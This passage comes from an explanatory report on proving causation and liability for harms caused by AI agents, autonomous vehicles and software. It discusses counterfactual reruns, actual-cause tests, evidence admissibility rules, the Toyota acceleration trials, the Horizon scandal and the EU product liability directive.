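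Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that this approach treats a random model as deterministic and that it assumes an engineer can replace the sampling procedure without changing the model. Two procedures can give every token the same probability but lead to different conclusions about what would have happened with a different prompt. Beckers proposes a simpler method that treats the model as random and works without access to its internals.

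The objection matters most when an expert reconstructs the draws with a procedure the operator never used, and less when the expert reruns the operator's own sampling software with its recorded seed. Even then, the comparison becomes less meaningful as the two texts diverge, because the same random draw may affect a command in one run and punctuation in the other. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recorded draws to produce versions of a student's writing that would earn a different score but stay close to the original. In a lawsuit, replaying draws will be most convincing when the harmful decision comes soon after the changed text.

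### When more than one cause was enough

Even with the draws held fixed, the but-for test fails if two factors were each enough to cause the harm, as when two agents wipe the same disk at the same time. If the second command arrives a moment after the first has wiped the disk, the first still fails the test, because the second would have wiped the disk without it. Lawyers call the late command a pre-empted cause.

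The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that handles both situations. Under the modified version that Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use, a set of events is an actual cause of a harm if:

1. The events and the harm both happened.
2. Changing those events would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding some other facts as they actually were.
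3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

When the commands arrive together, the pair is a cause and each command is only part of it. When one arrives late, the earlier command is a cause by itself, because the disk survives if the analyst removes that command while holding fixed the fact that the late one erased nothing. The late command isn't a cause, because removing it changes nothing.

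The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright set out in 1985, gives the same answers. It counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually existed. Each simultaneous command counts as a cause because it was enough to wipe a disk that still held data, but the late command doesn't because the disk was already empty. Du and Chen prove that the two tests pick out the same causes as long as adding an event can never prevent the harm. A car's neural network may not meet that condition, since an extra obstacle could make the car turn away from a crash.

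Obstacles 1 and 3 are both NESS causes in the simulated crash where either one was enough when combined with obstacles 5 and 6. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measures each factor's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of factors in the smallest actual cause that includes it. Obstacles 1 and 3 each get 1/2, because an expert has to remove both to prevent the crash. Removing obstacle 6 alone prevents the crash, so it gets 1. The paper also develops a version that measures how far an obstacle would have to move to prevent the crash. This version could suit a dispute over a small change in a car's surroundings better than a test that can only remove things.

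### Audita's records and verdicts

Audita applies these ideas to groups of AI agents and robots. Each participant signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect each message should have. After an accident, the system discards commands with no chain of effects leading to the harm, searches the rest for actual causes and grades them. Two simultaneous wipe commands get 1/2 each. If one takes effect first, it gets 1 and the later one gets 0. These grades are not shares of the damages and need not add up to 1.

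Audita then reruns the event without each proposed cause. If the agents use fixed models and deterministic software, one rerun can confirm the result exactly. Otherwise it compares repeated runs, and reports a cause only if the observed rate of harm falls by at least

δ + 2 × √(ln(4/α) ÷ 2*n*)

where δ is the smallest reduction that matters, α is the accepted chance of a false report and *n* is the number of runs of each kind. With 200 runs and α = 0.05, the second term is about 0.21. The drop from 60 deletions to 15 is 0.225, so it barely passes if δ is close to zero, while the drop from 60 to 40 fails.

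This test protects the accused, but it can miss rare faults because it uses the difference between the rates instead of their ratio. For the fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs with the defect and once in 100,000 without it, Audita would need about a billion runs of each kind. A court therefore shouldn't treat a cause as disproved just because it is missing from Audita's report.

Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent caused harm and breached a duty that the operators registered in advance. Du and Chen show why the duty requirement matters with a malicious agent that does harm only when it receives a certain innocent message, which makes the message's sender a true but-for cause. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the innocent agent was always a cause, but Audita never found it culpable.

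Du and Chen tested Audita on language-model agents that solved mathematics problems together. In 138 of 145 failures, a solving agent and the agent that combined the answers shared responsibility, so naming one culprit would have been misleading. Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model asked to judge the logs. In simulated robot accidents, Audita made no errors, and it blamed nobody in 300 accidents that had no culprit. Language-model judges always blamed someone in those 300 accidents, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

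The correct answers came from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so these results show that it applies the definition accurately, not that a court would agree with it. Changing only the registered duties changed who was culpable in about 70% of cases, so whoever writes the duties has considerable influence over the verdict. Audita also needs to rerun the system. On the 184 failures in Who&When, which are ordinary logs, a reduced version named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language-model judges.

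## Getting the technical evidence admitted

Before a jury hears about a replay, a simulation or a set of repeated runs, a judge has to admit the evidence. In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarizes the rule as requiring that the testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them to the facts of the case. The party offering a qualified expert has to show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The rule's text has included that standard only since 2023. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

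### The Daubert factors

Judges often use five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) to decide whether a method is reliable. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended this review to engineers and other technical experts and let judges choose the factors that suit the case.

| Factor | What to ask about a crash simulation | What to ask about resampling an agent |
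|---|---|---|
| Testing | Does it reproduce events that the expert did not use to adjust it? | Does the restored agent match the original when nothing is changed? |
| Error rate | How far are its speeds and distances from measured ones? | How often does the method find an effect when there is none? |
| Peer review | Have people who did not build the simulator published studies of it? | Have independent researchers published studies of the method? |
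| Standards | Did the expert decide beforehand how closely it had to match the crash? | Did the expert fix the edits, the number of runs and the definition of harm beforehand? |
| Acceptance | Do crash investigators rely on this type of simulation? | Do researchers rely on this type of rerun? |

The system's failure rate is easy to confuse with the study's error rate. An agent that deletes a company's records in 60 of 200 unchanged runs has a failure rate of 30%, but that figure doesn't measure how often the study would reach a wrong conclusion. To estimate the study's error rate, the expert can compare two sets of 200 unchanged runs. If the true deletion rate is 30%, chance alone would make the two sets differ by more than about nine percentage points only one time in 20. A fall from 60 deletions to 15 in 200 runs after an edit is a difference of 22.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation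 for it.

Another expert can check the study by repeating the runs and seeing whether the number of deletions is similar, even if the text differs. If the true rate is 30%, a second set of 200 runs should usually contain between 47 and 73 deletions. This responds to a defendant who might argue that nobody can check a study of a system that never does the same thing twice.

Errors are more likely if the expert tries many edits and reports only the one that seemed to work. If the expert tries 20 edits that have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

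Peer review and general acceptance are harder to show, since much of the research on rerunning agents dates from 2026 and no journal will have reviewed an experiment run for one lawsuit. This is a bigger problem in states such as California and New York, where courts decide whether to admit a new scientific technique mainly by whether it is generally accepted. In federal court, the expert can partly compensate with good evidence on testing and error rates.

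An expert can also apply a sound method to the wrong system, such as the model that replaced the one at issue. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) allows a judge to exclude an opinion when only the expert's word connects it to the data.

### Animations and simulations

An animation illustrates what a witness has already said, while a simulation calculates something that the witness then relies on. For example, an expert might work out by hand that a car without a braking delay would have stopped in 53 feet, and an artist's drawing of that stop would be an animation. If the expert instead loaded the driving software into a simulator and the program calculated where the car would stop, the result would be a simulation.

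Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, treats an animation of this kind as an illustrative aid. The judge weighs how much the animation helps jurors understand against the risk of misleading them, and jurors normally can't take it into the jury room during deliberations. A simulation offered to prove what would have happened must meet Rule 702. California makes a similar distinction. In *People v. Duenas* (2012), a murder case, the state's supreme court approved an animation of the shooting but explained that a party offering a simulation must show that the underlying technique is generally accepted.

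A party might call a simulation an animation to avoid that scrutiny. The judge can ask whether the computer supplied any fact the witness could not support without it.

Even an accurate video can mislead when the system's behavior varies between runs. If the car stops in time in 140 of 200 simulated runs, a clip of one successful stop makes that outcome look certain. Jurors should also hear about the 60 runs in which it didn't stop in time, and perhaps see one.

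### Attention maps as proof of cause

Experts may also offer an image that supposedly shows which parts of the input influenced a model's output. Many models calculate attention weights, which control how much information from each part of the input goes into each part of the output. If a map of these weights barely highlighted a pedestrian, jurors might conclude that the software had ignored her.

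In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested that kind of inference in more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes. They used PlanT 2.0, a model that receives a list of nearby objects and plans the car's speed and path. In each scene, they removed one object at a time and measured how much the plan changed.

Listing the same objects in a different order also changed the plan slightly, so the researchers first measured how much. They counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 meters per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 meters on average. Reordering alone exceeded each limit about 1% of the time.

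They then tried three ways of calculating attention scores. None found every relevant object, and all three tended to flag objects that had little or no effect. A looser cutoff caught more of the relevant objects but produced many more false alarms. Scores from the model's last layer, which researchers commonly use, did worst. Attention worked well on straight, single-lane roads but less well at intersections and on multi-lane roads.

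PlanT's developers had earlier tested its attention maps by letting a rule-based program drive using only the object that received the most attention, and checking whether the program avoided collisions. The test seemed to support the maps, but it could show only that the object was worth watching, not that PlanT's own plan depended on it.

An attention map is therefore weak proof of cause, as is a model's chain of thought, though the map can still help an expert choose which objects to remove. In the removal test, an object that fell below the threshold, a change of 2 meters per second (about 4.5 mph), could still have affected how badly someone was hurt. Removing objects one at a time also misses those that can substitute for each other, like the two obstacles in the simulated crash that Yaacov and colleagues studied.

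### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who uses AI, but it is less clear what happens when a party offers an AI's conclusion without an expert. Suppose the company's office manager pastes the agent's log into a chatbot and testifies that the chatbot identified the vendor's update as the cause. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a similar example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

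Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025, reprinted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The output would have had to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion from a person would be expert testimony. The proposed rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

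The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared the rule would encourage the practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

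Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the term would literally cover a computer printout. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, worried about the effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others objected to the cost of hiring experts. The Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem. The law firm Becker (2026) acknowledged that a user can steer an AI toward a preferred answer through prompts and selected inputs, but argued that courts can handle this through disclosure, cross-examination and competing experts.

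The objection about breadth is convincing, because injury claimants depend on routine data from phones and cars. Cost matters less in cases about learned systems, where the claimant usually needs an expert anyway.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges should consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless an expert shows through validation studies or similar evidence that the system is seldom wrong. Findings from AI tools that search an agent's log for the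 decisive step would be hard to admit under this test, since even recent models fail to identify that step about half the time.

The redraft could also affect a car's logs, because its definition of AI includes systems that make predictions or decisions. The effect would probably depend largely on why a party offers the log. An entry that reads "pedestrian, 40 meters" is direct evidence of what the software calculated. But if the carmaker offers it to prove where the pedestrian actually was, it is a machine's conclusion about the world, and the carmaker should have to show that it is reliable.

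Rule 707 has not taken effect. The committee chose not to publish the redraft and planned to consult technical experts in the fall on whether any rule was needed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on October 15. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

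The committee is also keeping in reserve a draft rule on deepfakes, which could matter to a claimant whose main evidence is a saved chat or a video. An opponent would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that AI was used to fabricate the item. The claimant would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Brinsa lists warning signs of fabrication that the committee's reporter has suggested, including a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it, so a claimant should keep the original export of a chat, not just screenshots.

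### What the Reference Manual tells judges

The 2025 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which US judges consult for background on technical subjects, has a chapter on AI by Baker and Hobart. They leave the rulings to judges but say a judge should ask, among other things, whether the system is doing the job it was designed for, whether the jury understands the system's strengths and limits, and whether the system is reliable and relevant to the issue.

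Baker and Hobart also warn against relying on precedent alone. AI systems differ in their methods, training data and real-world inputs, so courts need to examine each one in its own setting. A ruling that admitted a driving simulator in a dispute about braking would not settle whether the simulator's artificial camera images are good enough for a dispute about detection. If an expert uses one AI to analyze another, the judge may have to ask these questions about both.

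### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

Courts in England and Wales take nearly the opposite position, presuming that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that the computer was operating properly. According to the Law Gazette, Parliament repealed it in 1999 after the Law Commission, an official law reform body, advised that a presumption would work fairly. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that the older judge-made presumption then returned, leaving defendants to show that the computer had gone wrong.

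The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon to accuse the people who ran its branches of theft and false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls in branch accounts many times.

The presumption's exact role is disputed. Green thinks the cases might have gone differently if section 69 had still been law. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knows of no case against a branch operator in which anyone cited the presumption. The presumption probably harmed defendants indirectly, because courts expected them to identify a fault when the Post Office and its supplier had most of the information about faults. Lee Castleton faced the same difficulty in a civil case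 over a shortfall of about £25,000. He lost in 2007, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. According to EWI's *Call for evidence* (2025), the ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device only records. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a February 2026 proposal by members of the House of Lords to require prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. The presumption was still in place on March 10, when one member called it an "absurdity" in a debate also published by Parallel Parliament.

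These proposals concern criminal trials, so they would not directly help someone suing over a machine learning system. The presumption also fits such systems poorly, because a model's code can run as intended and still produce a bad output.

### What an expert report should disclose

In November 2026 So (2026), in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, reported on a judge's instruction to experts about the tools they use. For tests of a system that varies from run to run, an expert report should disclose:

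- the versions of the model, software and simulator, with their hashes and settings, and any known differences from the system that acted
- the number of runs of each kind, including trial runs, and how the expert decided when to stop
- every edit to the inputs, instructions or scene, including edits that the expert tried and dropped
- all runs that failed to show the effect, and any that the expert excluded, with the reasons
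- who or what judged the outcomes, how often a human check disagreed, and any other use of AI in the analysis

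## Proving a claim when the fault cannot be identified

Even admissible tests may not identify the fault. The evidence may show that an AI agent deleted a company's records or that a car sped up by itself, without showing which part of the design was to blame. Several legal doctrines let a claimant prove carelessness or a defect from the circumstances, and a few move the burden of proof to the defendant. All of them require the claimant to prove something else in place of how the failure happened.

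### Res ipsa loquitur

In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a pedestrian, who had no direct evidence of what had gone wrong inside. The judge held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing itself speaks". Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, notes that nearly every US state recognizes the doctrine. The details vary, but the claimant usually has to show that:

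- this type of accident does not ordinarily happen without negligence
- the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm
- the claimant's own conduct was not responsible

The jury may then infer that the defendant was negligent, but it doesn't have to. Control is easy to show when a company owns and operates a driverless taxi. It is harder to show with an AI agent, because the vendor supplies the model while the customer writes the instructions and decides which files the agent can access.

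The first requirement is met only if negligence is the probable explanation for the accident. If negligence is rare, it may not be the probable explanation even when it makes such accidents far more likely. Suppose that agents from careless vendors wrongly delete records in one job out of 1,000, and agents from careful vendors in one out of 100,000. If careless vendors handle 2% of ten million jobs, their agents cause 200 deletions and the careful vendors' agents cause 98, so a deletion probably involves carelessness. If careless vendors handle only 0.5% of the jobs, the figures are 50 and about 100, so a deletion probably doesn't involve carelessness. Jurors know from experience that barrels seldom fall out of well-run warehouses, but they have no such experience with AI agents, so the claimant will probably need an expert.

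Casey argues that the doctrine suits automated vehicles because their logs record how they behaved, and a court can judge that behavior without reading the software. In California's reports of collisions involving automated vehicles, investigators assigned fault without access to the code, and the automated system was at fault in two of 86. Casey also describes a 2017 collision in San Francisco involving a Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The car began moving left at 12 mph, abandoned the maneuver when the gap closed, and hit a motorcyclist riding between the lanes. The motorcyclist sued for negligent driving and soon settled.

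Cruise's account of the collision largely removed the need to explain the software's decision, but it did not establish who was careless. The police blamed the motorcyclist. Inference from logs also works less well when they omit something important, such as whether the car's sensors detected the motorcycle.

### The malfunction doctrine

Section 3 of the Restatement's volume on product liability applies similar reasoning to defects. Under the text that Casey quotes, the claimant must show that the incident "ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and was not solely the result of other causes. The defect must have existed when the product was sold or distributed, but the claimant doesn't have to identify it or prove that anyone was careless. Because of the word "solely", a user's mistake can contribute to the harm without defeating the inference.

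The doctrine works best when a product fails at something basic. If a company asks an agent to sort its order records into folders and the agent erases them all, a jury could reasonably infer a defect. The company would first have to rule out other explanations, such as an employee's instruction or a fault in its own database, and its main evidence would be the activity log. If an update may have introduced the defect long after the original sale, the claimant would have to persuade the court to treat the updated version as a newly distributed product.

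The malfunction doctrine is harder to apply to errors that users should expect. FDLI's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2022) describes a woman who suffered a second-degree burn from a medical device and relied on the doctrine without an expert. Skin burns were a known risk listed on the device's label. If a product burns some users even when it works as designed, a burn is weak evidence of a defect. A developer could similarly argue that all image recognition systems miss some pedestrians and that it had told its customers so.

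That defense shouldn't succeed merely because the developer gave a general warning that its model makes mistakes. The Restatement's commentary, which Casey also quotes, explains that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design. But the claimant may then need to prove that a safer design existed, which the malfunction doctrine was meant to make unnecessary. Some courts also restrict the doctrine. In Texas, *Ledesma* generally requires evidence of a specific defect.

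### A missing safeguard

A claimant can also leave the original mistake unexplained and argue that the developer should have stopped it from causing harm. This is an ordinary design claim. The claimant describes a safeguard, shows that it was a reasonable alternative, and proves that it would probably have prevented the injury.

Koopman, the engineer who later analyzed Waymo's school-bus violations, explained the engineering behind such a claim when he testified as an expert against Toyota in 2013. He called any safety-critical system defective in design if it has a single point of failure, a part whose failure can make the whole system unsafe (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). To find one, an engineer draws a fault tree, which starts from the accident and traces back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If one fault alone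 could cause the accident, the design needs a second, independent part that would also have to fail.

Toyota's engine computer had many failsafes, but Koopman objected that they ran on the same processors as the calculations they were checking. He said a computer testing itself might catch 19 faults out of 20. That isn't enough for a large fleet. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten million hours of driving, two million cars each driven 400 hours a year will have 80 such faults a year, and the self-tests will miss four. The argument doesn't depend on knowing which fault occurred in a particular car.

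This argument suits learned systems because their developers know that the model will sometimes be wrong. Having an AI agent review its own deletion command repeats the weakness Koopman described, since whatever caused the agent to issue a wrong command may also cause it to approve that command. A separate program that blocks mass deletions until a person approves them is independent of the model. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs likewise argued that Tesla should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot.

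The claimant still has to prove that the safeguard would have worked. If employees approve every request without reading it, an approval step would have changed nothing. Records of their decisions on similar requests would help prove the claim. If employees rejected 70% of other unnecessary deletions, they would probably have rejected this one.

Juries do not always accept the theory. The first major trial over sudden acceleration in Toyotas concerned a missing brake override, a system that cuts engine power when the driver brakes, according to Cole Legal Group's *Toyota Plaintiffs Target Vehicle Electronics* (2013). After two months of testimony in Los Angeles, the jury found Toyota not liable for the driver's death, NZ Herald reports.

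### Why the federal court let the St. John claim proceed

The Toyota cases are the closest precedent for a suspected software fault that nobody can reproduce. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick. Many injured drivers said these problems did not explain their crashes and blamed the electronic throttle control, in which software sets how far the throttle opens. Toyota won the first two injury trials to reach verdicts after the recalls, in New York in 2011 and Philadelphia in 2013, according to Claims Journal (2013).

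Ida St. John was 83 when her 2005 Camry crashed in Georgia in April 2009. She testified that the car accelerated when she took her foot off the brake, and that braking again did not stop it. Claims Journal reports that Toyota had never recalled that model for unintended acceleration. Her estate's experts found weaknesses in the software but could not identify which one caused the crash or reproduce the acceleration under similar conditions. Toyota asked federal judge James Selna to end the case without a trial, arguing that she had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

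Selna refused in October 2013. midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing*, a summary of the decision, says that Georgia law did not require the estate to pinpoint one defect when there was evidence of a malfunction and the car could not record such failures. A jury could infer a design defect from St. John's testimony combined with evidence of other similar incidents, departures from coding standards, single points of failure and feasible safer designs. The estate could also argue that Toyota had failed to warn drivers after the sale. Selna dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because the estate was no longer pursuing it, and the negligence claim because of how Georgia law treats negligent design.

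The estate did worse when its experts were more specific. Selna excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested for it and hadn't. He also struck a report in which an expert claimed to identify the responsible bug, because it was four months late, according to OC Weekly. A claimant may therefore do better with a general case supported by good evidence than with a precise theory that nobody has tested. An expert who blames a learned system's behavior on a particular training method or input should test that theory by experiment before offering the opinion.

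The ruling let a jury hear the claim but did not decide that the software had caused the crash. According to *Toyota Loses Bid to Get Acceleration Suit Thrown Out* (Fisk and Callahan, 2013), the case would have been the first of the consolidated federal claims to reach a jury. An Oklahoma state court heard a similar case sooner.

### What the Bookout jury heard

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in another 2005 Camry when, she said, the car would not slow down. It ran across the road at the bottom of the ramp and into an embankment. Her friend Barbara Schwarz died, and Bookout spent five months recovering. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a group critical of Toyota, describes the evidence at the 2013 trial.

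The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had spent more than 20 months reading Toyota's source code. The software ran as a set of programs called tasks. Barr testified that a change to a single bit in memory could stop a task, and that one of them, known at trial as Task X, controlled both the throttle and many of the failsafes. If Task X stopped, the throttle could stay open while the failsafes meant to close it were disabled. A monitoring program was supposed to detect when a task stopped, but Barr said its design prevented it from doing so for any major task. The software also discarded error codes, which could explain why a failure left no trace. Barr concluded that the failure of Task X had more likely than not caused the crash.

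Koopman criticized how Toyota had developed the software, which had more than 10,000 global variables (values that any part of the program can change). He considered five or ten acceptable. Barr counted 81,514 violations of the car industry's voluntary coding rules. These figures support an inference that the software contained bugs, but they don't show which bug, if any, affected Bookout's car.

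The plaintiffs also had physical evidence. Bookout had pulled the parking brake, and the Camry had left a 150-foot skid mark from one rear tire and a 25-foot mark from the other. Beasley Allen, the plaintiffs' law firm, says that Toyota blamed Bookout for pressing the accelerator by mistake but could never explain the longer mark. The firm also says Toyota's own tests showed that a properly working car would have stopped before the embankment.

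The skid marks are strong evidence that Bookout was trying to stop, but weaker evidence about which pedal she was pressing, because a driver who had confused the pedals might also have reached for the parking brake. Toyota's tests have a similar limitation, because a working car would have stopped if she was braking but might not have if her foot was on the accelerator.

The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled hours later, before the jury could set punitive damages. Safety engineers continued to argue about causation. A post in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* (2013) suggested that the evidence showed plausible ways for the software to cause unintended acceleration but "nothing directly linking" them to the crash. A reply pointed out that NASA, which had studied the software for the government, had not ruled out the software as a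 cause, and that the car's event recorder had missed some events that testers knew had occurred. In a statement published in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr said his team had found the specific defects that NASA could not.

Barr's testimony about Task X was good evidence of general causation. His conclusion about specific causation depended largely on believing Bookout's account and rejecting pedal error. A civil verdict can legitimately rest on that, but another jury could have decided differently. Three other juries found for Toyota, in cases with different facts and theories.

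Barr's review of the code was central to the *Bookout* trial, so Casey overstates the point in reading the Toyota litigation as proof that claimants can establish fault without a searching code review. The plaintiffs didn't have to find the exact fault, but they needed detailed access to the code to show that such a fault was plausible. In a case about a learned model, the equivalent evidence would concern the developer's tests, the model's known failures and the safeguards around it more than the style of the code. An expert with access to the model could also measure how often it fails, which Barr could not do for a rare memory error.

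### When one of several companies is responsible

An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and run on a third company's servers. The claimant may be able to prove that something went wrong without knowing whose part failed. California courts have developed three well-known responses to this type of problem:

- In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and he could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable.
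- In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The court let him use res ipsa loquitur against the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious, and expected them to explain what had happened.
- In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the drug that her mother took decades earlier. The court allowed claims against manufacturers of the same drug in proportion to their market shares.

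*Summers* fits a case in which two vendors each carelessly allowed their agents to send a command to wipe a disk, and the log doesn't show which command took effect. If only one agent sent a command and the log doesn't show which, one of the vendors may have done nothing wrong. To rely on *Summers*, the claimant would then have to prove that both vendors were careless in some relevant way, for example by giving their agents unnecessary permission to delete files.

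*Ybarra* is attractive when each company holds a different part of the log, since it gives each one a reason to produce its part. But many courts are reluctant to apply it to defendants who were not jointly responsible for the claimant's safety. *Sindell* is the least useful of the three because competing models are not identical in the way the drug was, and users normally know which service they were using.

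### The EU's presumptions of defect and causation

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, so a car first sold that November remains under the old rules. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from December 9.

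The directive gives rights only to natural persons. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property that is not used exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction of data that is not used professionally. Someone whose AI agent deleted family photographs could therefore claim for the resulting losses, but the company that lost its order records could not.

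Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could mean explaining a log's format instead of delivering a large volume of unlabeled entries.

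Under Article 10, the claimant must prove defect, damage and causation, with five exceptions. The last column of the table gives examples of how a developer might respond.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Evidence that might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Reliable tests of the version that acted |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | Proof that another feature gave the same protection |
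| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | A log showing that the user ordered the action |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Reruns in which the harm still occurs without the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and defect or causation is likely | Defect, causation or both | A replay that identifies another cause |

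A claimant can try to use these presumptions in sequence. Suppose a home robot injures its owner, and the manufacturer refuses to hand over the activity log. The court presumes that the robot was defective. If the injury is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. The second step may be disputed, because it requires the claimant to have "established" a defect, and a court could hesitate to treat a presumed defect as established. It is also hard to say what harm is typical of a defect nobody has described. The owner should therefore allege a definite defect, such as a failure to detect people nearby, even if the reason for it is unknown.

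The presumption for undisclosed evidence does not expressly require intent, unlike the severe penalties for lost data under US federal rules. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A manufacturer that never kept a log has none to disclose, so its customer may have to rely on the last presumption in the table.

The directive's preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of something excessively difficult to explain. Claimants still have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. This concession matters more in the many European countries whose courts ordinarily require more certainty. It may look small to an American lawyer, since "more likely than not" is already the normal civil standard in the United States.

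A developer could try to rebut the presumption of causation by rerunning the system with and without the alleged defect. If the harm is common in both sets of runs, the maximum probability that the defect caused it can fall below 50%. The developer can make this argument only if it kept the state needed to start the runs. The directive sets no standard for how strong the rebuttal must be.

Article 11 gives the developer a separate defense if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find the defect while the product was under its control. Showing that its own engineers did not expect the defect is not enough. The developer also can't escape liability by proving that a later software update introduced the defect if it controlled that update.

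The directive also reduces the claimant's need to identify which component failed. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defective components it integrated, including software, and must then seek reimbursement from the supplier. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the companies owe, although the injured person's own fault can.

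### How far member states have adopted the directive

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and the law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

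A delay in writing the directive into national law matters because a claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a court may be unable to read a presumption of causation into a statute that contains none. Courts in neighboring countries could therefore decide similar injury cases differently.

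National laws may also differ once in force. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the last presumption easier to obtain. The directive doesn't expressly allow countries to change that threshold, so courts may have to decide whether these versions are valid.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the AI's output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault influenced the output, if that was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems.

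This presumption would have addressed the hardest step in many of these cases, which is linking a developer's carelessness to what its model did. A claimant might prove that a developer skipped a safety test and that its agent deleted files, but be unable to show that the test would have changed the agent's behavior. Unlike the product liability directive, the proposal would also have helped businesses. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own rules therefore still govern claims based on fault.

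### California's AB 316

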